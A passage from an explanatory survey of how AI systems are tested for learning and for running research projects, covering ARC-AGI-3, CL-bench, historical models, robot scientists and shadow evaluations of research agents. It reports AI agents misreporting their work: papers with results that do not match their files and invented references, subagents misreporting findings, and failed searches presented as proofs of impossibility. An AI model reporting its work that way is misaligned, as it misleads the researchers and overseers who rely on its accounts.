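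Two other high scores need more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect result with a general kit for building agents. If the company tested on the public games, its score isn't comparable with those in the table, because anyone can study the public games in advance. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves.

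The other is the public competition on the website Kaggle, where systems had to run without internet access on the fully private games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, Faisal reports. The runner-up was Yi-Chia Chen of the Austrian Fields Model Initiative, whose press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the margin as 1.4 points among 4,923 teams. These results are impressive for systems that anyone can download, but the teams designed them for ARC-AGI-3, so by Chollet's standard the scores partly reflect how well the teams understood the benchmark.

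### Astra's notation and tools

ARC Prize publishes recordings of its tests, which show that Astra kept track of each game with notes in a shorthand it invented for that game. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. ARC Prize calls this an improvised algebraic shorthand but does not call it a programming language. In July, Opus 5 had similarly written equations for reflections.

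The notation is good evidence that Astra had worked out the rules, because a plan of this kind only works if the rules behind it are right. It is weaker evidence of invention, because programmers and puzzle solvers often use similar shorthand and the training data must contain a great deal of it. Astra still had to find for itself which objects and operations this game contained.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In the game tu93, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. When it met guards, it wrote a second program for combat and then a third to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth compared predictions with what happened on the screen. In other games it wrote search programs and small libraries of functions. Nobody asked it to write any of these, so this is a modest case of a system automating its own work. However,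 the tools did not contribute to the 62.7% or the 99.9%, and the human players had no comparable tools.

With the adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Instead, models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid participants roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

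### Whether the models learned to learn or learned the genre

Every model that did well on ARC-AGI-3 appeared after the format became public, so a company could have trained its model on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The model would then have practised the general routine of trying each key, watching what changes and guessing the goal.

Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Witness, offers some evidence on this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules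 in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

The model stated the rules before making a move, when it had no experience of the game to learn from, so it must have recognised the type of game. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

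As of July, the gains were most likely real but larger on games that resembled the benchmark. The same may not be true of Astra, which is a much stronger player. The best check would be a new set of games by designers who had never seen ARC-AGI-3. People also get better at a genre by playing it, and experienced gamers still learn when they play a new game. But their advantage comes from earlier experience, which Chollet's definition subtracts.

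ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Faisal reports that it plans to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. That is closer to Hassabis's wish for a machine that could invent a game as good as Go.

### Learning from an invented manual

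Most unfamiliar material comes as text, such as a new employer's rules or the manual for an unusual machine. Shihan Dou and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University designed *CL-bench* (2026) to test whether models can learn from such documents. The benchmark contains 500 documents and 1,899 tasks. Specialists invented some of the material, altered some from real sources, and based the rest on very recent or obscure knowledge. The documents include the laws of imaginary countries and the rules of new games.

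One document is the manual for an unfamiliar system that controls delivery drones. A user asks for a flight in ordinary language, and the model has to turn the request into code that uses the manual's functions and obeys its safety rules. General knowledge of programming helps with the form of the answer, but the model needs the manual to know the function names and which checks must come first.

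Each task has a list of requirements that a correct answer must meet, about 17 on average, and a language model checks them one by one. An answer scores 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. In the drone task, an answer that plans the flight perfectly but omits one compulsory safety check scores 0.

At the launch in February 2026, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These figures look worse than they are because a model must meet every requirement to solve a task. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 17 would be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. This is only a rough estimate because real mistakes tend to occur together, but a model could have learned most of a document and still score low. All-or-nothing scoring is sensible for drone flights but would be too harsh for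 a history lesson. The models also date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

To check that the material was new, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the tasks without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1%. This rules out answering from memory, which most benchmarks can't do. The documents may still resemble familiar ones, though. The laws of an imaginary country, for example, still include courts and contracts, because the specialists who wrote them knew about real law.

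CL-bench leaves the model less to do than ARC-AGI-3 does. People have already collected everything the model needs to know in one place and written a precise question, so it doesn't have to explore or work out what would count as success. But the material is much closer to what people learn at work.

### A language model from 1930

The third way to guarantee novelty is to train a model on old text and then show it something more recent. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text predates the digital computer, so a programming language is almost entirely new to talkie.

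The three researchers gave talkie some example Python programs, followed by problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They also trained a modern twin, a model with the same design, on web text instead of the old books and newspapers. Without this comparison, a failure by talkie could mean either that it could not learn Python from a few examples or that a model of its size could not program at all.

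The twin did far better than talkie, which solved a few problems. Larger versions of talkie solved more than smaller ones, but all the correct solutions were either very short or slight changes to a program in the examples. In the most interesting solution, talkie had a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f", and had to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

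That edit was small but sensible. Talkie seems to have connected the idea of undoing a cipher, which people in 1930 knew well, with a symbol in an unfamiliar notation. But reversing a sign in somebody else's function is still a long way from learning to program. Talkie is also a fairly small model trained on much less text than leading models, so we can't infer that a larger one would fail.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text proved difficult. Libraries misdate books, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction. Talkie can state some facts about the Second World War and the postwar division of Germany, even though the researchers tried to filter out such passages. The researchers also used a present-day Claude model to judge Talkie's answers when they trained it to hold a conversation, and this could pass on modern habits.

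How much a leak matters depends on the test. A few paragraphs about post-war Germany would not help a model write Python, and text containing enough Python to teach the language would be easy to find. A test on history or physics is much more vulnerable, because a single misdated textbook could contain the answer. Researchers at the University of Zurich have designed Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with cut-offs at several dates between 1913 and 1946. Comparing neighbouring models could help expose leaks, since a model whose answers refer to events after its cut-off has probably been trained on later text.

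### Pre-1900 physics and the Einstein Test

Michael Hla tried the same approach on a more ambitious question with *Machina Mirabilis* (2026). He trained a small model on text from before 1900, then described to it experiments whose results the physics of the time could not explain, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal. Max Planck and Albert Einstein explained these results between 1900 and 1905 by supposing that energy comes in fixed amounts. Some of the model's answers contained similar ideas, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy. Hla considered the model too small for sustained reasoning and described the successes as glimpses of intuition.

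Even that may be generous. Isaac Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length, so a model could produce the right phrase by reviving an old idea. Einstein also gave a formula linking the energy of the electrons to the frequency of the light, which experimenters could test. Hla had also picked out the experiments that turned out to matter, whereas a physicist in 1899 faced hundreds of unexplained results and did not know which would overturn the theory.

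David Benrimoh, Nace Mikus and Ariel Rosenfeld have proposed a stricter version, the Einstein Test, in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. A system receives only the information available before a great discovery and has to reproduce that discovery or something formally equivalent. Hassabis has suggested one such test, in which a model with no knowledge from after 1911 would try to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

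A 1911 cut-off makes the task easier than it sounds. Einstein had decided by 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he published a prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. The geometry he needed also existed, though he didn't learn of it until 1912, from Marcel Grossmann. A model trained on all this would have to finish work Einstein had already begun. With a 1905 cut-off, it would also have to recognise that gravity was the problem to work on.

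Grading is also difficult. If the examiners ask for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have stated the problem for the model. If they ask only for something important, the model may produce thousands of theories, and examiners who already know the answer can pick out the right one, which nobody could have done for Einstein. The test should therefore require the model to choose one theory itself and give reasons that a physicist of 1911 could have checked. One such reason for choosing general relativity is that it accounts for a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades.

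A pass would be extraordinary evidence, provided no later material had leaked into the training text. A failure would mean much less, because there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best. The systems that have recently proved famous conjectures learned from far more material, including a century of later mathematics. Results from talkie or *Machina Mirabilis* therefore do not show that such systems cannot have new ideas.

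### Whether the learning lasts

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games require several abilities, including carrying lessons from one level to the next, which it calls continual learning. But Astra keeps these lessons only until the game ends. Its parameters do not change during a game, and its notes and stored reasoning do not carry over to the next one. If it played tu93 again a week later, it would have to rediscover the guards, which a person would probably remember.

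The same is true of the other designs. A model that has mastered the drone manual must be given the manual again for the next request, and talkie cannot write Python once the examples are removed. Lasting learning would be hard to detect in the ARC games anyway, because the designers made them as different from one another as possible, so what a system learns in one is of little use in the next.

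For many purposes this hardly matters. A company can store the manual and supply it every time, and an agent that writes its own tools, as Astra did in PRO-LONG, can save them to a disk. Developers can also adjust a model's parameters while it works on a test, a technique called test-time training that helped a team reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. But stored notes use up some of the text a model can read at once, and somebody has to decide which notes to keep. New training can also damage old skills, which is why Schmidhuber's PowerPlay rechecked every earlier task.

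A test of lasting learning would need at least two sessions. In the first, the system would learn an invented subject. In the second, after some weeks and many unrelated jobs, it would face a harder problem that depends on the subject, without access to the original material. The examiners could give the same problem to a fresh copy of the model, with and without the original system's notes. If the fresh copy did just as well with the notes, the learning would be stored in them, and anyone assessing the system's achievements would have to ask who designed its method of keeping notes.

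## Systems that run a whole research project

A research project needs all the abilities discussed so far. It requires choosing a question, designing a study, writing the code or preparing the equipment, running the experiment, judging the result, revising the plan and writing up the findings. Engineers say that a system closes the loop when it uses the result of one experiment to choose the next, with no person in between.

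### Adam's experiments on yeast

Ross King and colleagues built the robot scientist Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales and described it in *Science* in 2009. They presented it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that enzymes must drive certain chemical reactions in yeast, but they didn't know which genes encoded some of those enzymes.

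Adam began with a logical model of the yeast's metabolism that King's team had written, and picked out the enzymes with no known gene. It searched databases for genes that encode these enzymes in other species, then searched the yeast's genes for similar sequences. Each match gave a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the enzyme.

To test a hypothesis, Adam grew an ordinary strain of yeast and a strain lacking the gene, each with and without a substance connected to the reaction. If the hypothesis is right, the substance should affect the two strains differently. Adam measured their growth for up to five days and compared the growth curves statistically. It could start more than a thousand of these experiments a day, and people only had to refill its supplies and remove the waste.

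A 2004 version of the system chose experiments by weighing the cost of each one against how many of the remaining hypotheses its result was likely to eliminate. Choosing this way cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its measurements supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. The team found that other scientists had already established six of the 20, but Adam's incomplete database lacked those findings. Adam concluded that three different genes encode an enzyme that helps make the amino acid lysine, and the team's own laboratory tests supported this conclusion.

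The new results meet Lenat's standard for novelty, because neither the builders nor the users knew the answers. However, King's team had chosen the organism, the gap in knowledge and the form every hypothesis would take.

The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams objected in a letter to *Science* titled *Machines Fall Short of Revolutionary Science*. They relied on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal science, which solves puzzles within an accepted framework, and revolutionary science, which replaces the framework. They saw no mechanism by which a machine could start a revolution, even if it contributed to normal science. King's team replied in the journal that August. In their writing on Adam that year, they argued that scientific ability forms a continuum from robots through most working scientists to Newton and Einstein, and that machines might advance along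 it as they had in chess.

The critics were right about Adam, which could only propose links between genes and enzymes. But their standard would also exclude almost every human scientist, and the comparison with chess is weak because research has no fixed rules for winning.

### How Sakana's AI Scientist works

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the AI Scientist with academic colleagues in August 2024. It studies machine learning, where the experiments are themselves programs, so it does not need a robot. The first version worked in five steps:

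1. People supply a small working program, such as one that trains a language model.
2. A language model suggests changes to investigate, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to rule out ideas that already exist.
3. A coding assistant plans a series of experiments, edits the program and runs it. If the program crashes, the assistant reads the error message and tries again. It takes notes after each run and adjusts the plan.
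4. The model writes a paper section by section, with charts and references.
5. A model reviews the paper under a conference's guidelines and scores it.

Each paper cost about $15. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the system independently in 2025. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and its novelty check classed well-known ideas as new.

The second version, from April 2025, no longer needs people to supply a starting program. It tries several versions of an experiment, sets aside those that crash, and builds on the most promising ones. It first gets a basic experiment working, then tunes the settings, runs the main study, and finally removes parts of the method to see which matter.

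Sakana's team entered three papers written by this version in a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might come from a machine, but not which ones. The team had given the system the workshop's broad theme and picked the three papers from a larger set.

One paper, about a training method that failed to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was high enough for acceptance, but the other two papers scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand.

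This was an achievement, since the reviewers did not know who had written the paper. But workshops typically accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. This workshop was also about methods that had unexpectedly failed, so a system whose ideas often don't work was well suited to it. Sakana's own team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

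The team published a fuller account of the AI Scientist in *Nature* in March 2026. By then, another company, Intology, had reported that a paper by its system Zochi had won a place at the main ACL conference on language processing in 2025. People had helped to prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

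### Three ways to judge the research

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | Reviewers treat the machine's paper like any other | Decisions are erratic, and developers need not report rejections |
| Tasks with an objective score | Easy to repeat, with little dispute over the result | People have already chosen the question and the measure |
| Grading by people who have worked on the same question | They can spot faults that other reviewers would miss | They may prefer their own approach, and each review takes a lot of work |

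Peer review is a weak test even of human papers. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

A company can also exploit this randomness by submitting many papers, because its system can write them cheaply. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An acceptance therefore means little unless the company says how many papers it submitted and how it selected them. Sakana's team did report its two rejections.

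ResearchGym, which Aniketh Garikaparthi, Manasi Patwardhan and Arman Cohan introduced in February 2026, uses objective scores instead. They took five well-regarded conference papers and kept the data, the earlier methods and the scoring programs, but removed the new method each paper had proposed. An agent then has to invent its own method and beat the earlier ones. An agent using GPT-5 did so in only one of 15 runs. In one run, though, it also beat the method in the original paper.

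*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test with newer models. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which came from a recent paper that the models had never seen. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is a little unfair, because SDPO was a success that its inventors chose to publish, and most human attempts would also fall short of it. The test also covered only one technique.

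Both tests specify the number to improve, so the agent doesn't have to decide what evidence would answer the question or whether the question needs restating.

### Six days on two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed "shadow evaluations" to test those decisions. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked one of the paper's authors to review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online or recall it from training, and the reviewer had spent months on the same question.

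Kirgis and colleagues used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. For each paper, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had a computer with full internet access, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The original deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth because both agents had submitted drafts that fell below the standard for acceptance in their own reviews. They also fixed a fault in the harness and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be easier to read.

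The first project, Personas, studied whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, when a quick test of the first method gave some positive results. Much later, it gave a rival method the same amount of training, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim.

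The second project, TabPFN, concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the data they were given for reference. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the model's internal workings and goes off only when accuracy has fallen. It considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that such an alarm was impossible. It never resumed the search, though it had about 110 hours left.

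David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The Personas paper scored highest on originality. Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one, and Nguyen called the step from a few failed signals to a claim of general impossibility "a huge leap".

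Both projects had some value. The Personas agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which interested the reviewers because training on harmful answers themselves can have that effect. The TabPFN agent also devised an alarm that does not use the model's internals and that beat two established methods on artificial data. But its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1.

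### The five failure modes

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgement of what a good paper requires.** The agents drew broad conclusions from small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data.
- **Uncreative responses to setbacks.** When a reviewer criticised the design, they added caveats or narrowed the claim instead of finding a better test.
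- **Failure to backtrack.** They revised details repeatedly but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time.
- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to obtain.

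The agents could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw nothing but the paper, and it rejected every draft. Its reviews already contained many of the main criticisms that human reviewers later made. For example, the review of the Personas agent's draft criticized the traits as "hand-picked", as Africa later did. But that review listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agent treated them all as equally important. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing program that had recommended acceptance.

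Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The reviews therefore don't show that a model can recognise bad research better than it can produce good research. If a model can do this, developers could use its reviews as a verifier and train agents to satisfy it. A proper test would mix the agents' drafts with strong papers and check whether the reviewer told them apart. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found only weak agreement between automated judges and scientists on ideas nobody had carried out.

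The five failures may have different remedies. A better harness could enforce a page limit or remind an agent how much money is left. It is harder to build a harness that keeps an agent from treating six failed signals as proof of impossibility. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples, much the same fault it was supposed to correct.

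### How far the result extends

Two projects are a very small sample, and both reviewers had a stake in the outcome. They knew a machine had written the papers, had their own answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They published the reviews for others to check, along with logs for the project that was already public. The specific complaints, such as the missing real-world data, are easier to verify than the scores.

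The evaluation also lacks a human comparison. The original papers took months of work and far more computing. A good researcher with six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection, but perhaps would not have claimed to have proved an impossibility. The agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a negative result. A later version could let them report that they had not found an answer.

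Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset in which the new data differed from the old. But its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new. It also budgeted badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. The budgeting problem therefore seems to depend on the model and harness, while both agents ran weak experiments.

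Newer models have since surpassed both. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They planned further projects with Fable 5 and Opus 5. Until someone repeats the method with current models, the best evidence on those models comes from other kinds of test.

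### What 117 papers looked like with their files open

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents short guidelines and 13 areas of computer science to work in, from operating systems to computer vision. Each agent chose its own questions and wrote three papers in each area, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. The researchers then compared the manuscripts with the code and results behind them, whereas most reviewers see only a manuscript.

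They first used an automatic reviewer that reads only the manuscript. It gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). This is weak evidence of the papers' quality, because the automatic reviewer scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart.

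The researchers then inspected every paper and its files. The table shows how often they found reported results that did not match the files, or references that did not exist.

| Agent and model | Average score from manuscript | Results did not match files | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.24 | 77% | 72% |

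Codex was by far the most reliable, but the reviewer that saw only the manuscripts had placed it well behind Claude Code. When AI reviewers could also see the files, Claude Code's average score fell by 0.85 points and Codex's by 0.42, which reduced the gap from 0.52 to 0.09. The reviewer without the files had evidently rewarded some papers for results that the experiments never produced.

Most of Codex's papers were careful empirical studies, but many were too small to support a general conclusion, and some were explicitly pilot studies. Kimi Code mostly proposed new methods with impressive names, but often didn't build everything it had planned. It averaged 4.1 hours per project, compared with 13 for Claude Code.

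Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They mainly checked whether the results and references were genuine and left novelty to the automatic reviewers, so their verdict is stronger evidence about rigour than about whether the agents chose good questions. The models date from early 2026, and the high rates of fabrication may have fallen since. The shadow evaluations offer some support for this, since Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that Opus 4.8 had disguised its results. Some of its subordinate agents misreported findings on five occasions, but the main agent caught every case.

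### Engineering failures and failures of judgement

Engineering was once an obvious obstacle, as the AI Scientist's coding errors showed. By July 2026, the agents in the shadow evaluations could debug rented machines, run hundreds of experiments and assemble a complete paper. They overcame every technical problem except the fault in OpenClaw. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

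Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tested models on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they would expect of a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement.

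One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows the difference. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. This engineering error was easy to fix, but Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, where a researcher with better judgement would have first suspected a problem with the experiment.

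Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for a system that must judge its own results.

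An average score of 82% does not mean that a model can do 82% of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest, and someone still has to find and fix the faults. Epoch's staff also set the standard and did the grading, so another employer might be more easily satisfied. Still, Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, a task it removed from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

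The most favourable evidence on rigour comes from a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks in human-run laboratories, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. People set broad themes, and the agents chose their own hypotheses, designs and analyses. They exchanged criticism and publicly corrected their mistakes. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, their studies scored higher for rigour, clarity and how carefully they stated their claims. But only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents mostly made small changes to existing benchmarks.

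Language models supplied at least some of those ratings. If they shared the bias towards machine-made questions that Sinhahajari and colleagues found, the real difference in novelty would be larger. The high marks for rigour are less reliable, because running the code at the agents' own journal exposed errors that reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

Anthropic noticed a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, during an exercise on biological risks. The company's assessment, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rates the model as highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but says it overestimates the novelty of minor variations on existing work. An agent with this fault could carry out a flawless study of a trivial question and have no reason to stop.

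Most of these tests, though, combine two separate faults, choosing a poor question and misjudging a result. Future shadow evaluations could separate them by giving one agent only the question and another both the question and the original paper's experimental plan. If the second agent wrote a good paper, the first agent's main problem would be designing the study. If the second agent ran the right experiments but still drew the wrong conclusion, the fault would lie in judging the results.

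## Counting the human contribution to a machine's result

Kirgis and colleagues reported how people stepped in during their shadow evaluations, so readers can judge how much of the work the agents did. Announcements of machine discoveries often give less detail about human involvement. Researchers have proposed several criteria for how much of a result to credit to the machine. These criteria differ mainly in which human contributions they count.

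### The Lovelace Test and AlphaGo's move 37

The Lovelace Test depends on what the machine's own designers know. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed it because people trying to pass Turing's test had resorted to tricking the judges, which is much harder to do to a designer. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out the conditions. A machine passes if:

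- it produces an output
- it does so by a process it can repeat, so the output isn't the result of a hardware fault
- its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

AlphaGo's move 37 clearly meets the first condition and, if the program can repeat its search, the second. Whether it meets the third depends on what kind of explanation the designer has to give, which the test does not specify. DeepMind's engineers could describe how they had trained the networks and how the search chose between moves. They could also report that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. But nobody could explain, in terms that would help a Go player, why the networks' millions of parameters led the program to choose the move.

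In Mind Matters' interview *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord accepted that developers often do not know how systems like AlphaGo reach their results, but denied that AlphaGo was a true contender. He argued that Go is intrinsically easy because people can define perfect play and know that an algorithm for it exists. He would be more impressed if a machine produced a good novel, once he had checked that nobody had stored passages of it in the machine.

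This reply excludes too much. A simple program could in principle find any mathematical proof by checking every possible text in order of length. By Bringsjord's reasoning, finding a proof would then never show originality, even when a person did it.

Riedl reports the opposite objection, that no machine could ever pass because anyone with the resources to build it could also explain its output, given enough time. If the machine learns, they could work out what data it would have needed to produce that output. Riedl's own version of the test therefore doesn't require the output to be unexplainable. Instead, a person asks for something such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and keeps adding requirements until the machine fails. This version is much easier to run, but the person now supplies the problem.

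Neither version measures the human contribution. A designer may be unable to explain an output and still have done most of the work behind it, for example by choosing the task, the training data and the score.

### Koza's criteria and a seven-item sorting network

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, judged machines by their results. He developed genetic programming, which starts with a population of random programs, keeps the better ones, and makes new programs by altering and recombining them. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, calls a result human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

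- It matches a past patent, improves on one or would qualify for one today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time.
- It equals or beats an entry in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
- It deserves publication as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
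- It equals or beats something the field considered an achievement when it first appeared.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs they wrote.

Koza listed 76 results that met at least one of these criteria. In 1997, for example, he and three colleagues used genetic programming to produce a sorting network for seven items. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. Their network had 16 steps, two fewer than one in a 1962 patent, so it met the first criterion and counted as human-competitive. But it was not new. People had already found 16-step networks in the 1960s and proved that no shorter one exists.

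The Humies, annual prizes for results of this kind, used the same eight criteria until 2026. The Humies' list of winners, *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, now gives four stricter criteria. A result must be a patentable new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a hard problem, or win a competition, and the seven-item network would meet none of these criteria.

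Both lists ignore how much help the machine received. In *Genetic Programming IV* (2003), Koza and his co-authors therefore defined a ratio:

AI ratio = what the automated method delivers / the intelligence a person supplies to apply it to the problem

They wanted this ratio to be high. They thought the chess computer Deep Blue had a low ratio because it beat the world champion only after its builders had put a great deal of chess knowledge into it.

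The ratio for the sorting network depends on what people supplied. Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, list five things a user must specify before any run: the inputs, the basic operations, a measure of success, settings such as the population size, and a rule for stopping. For the network, the basic operation is to compare and swap, and the measure of success is how many test sequences the network sorts correctly. All of this fits on a page, and the machine finds the 16 steps, so the ratio looks high.

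However, neither part of the ratio has a unit. For instance, it isn't clear how much intelligence goes into choosing the test sequences. Seven different numbers can appear in 5,040 orders, but a theorem guarantees that a network which sorts all 128 sequences of seven zeros and ones will sort any seven numbers. Anyone who tests only those 128 sequences is contributing human mathematics to the result.

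The ratio also leaves out the intelligence people put into the method itself. This mattered less for genetic programming, which starts from random programs. A language model, however, has learned from the writing of millions of people. If it produced a proof from a one-sentence prompt, the ratio would be very high, even if most of the argument came from a textbook in the training data.

### Two scales for mathematics

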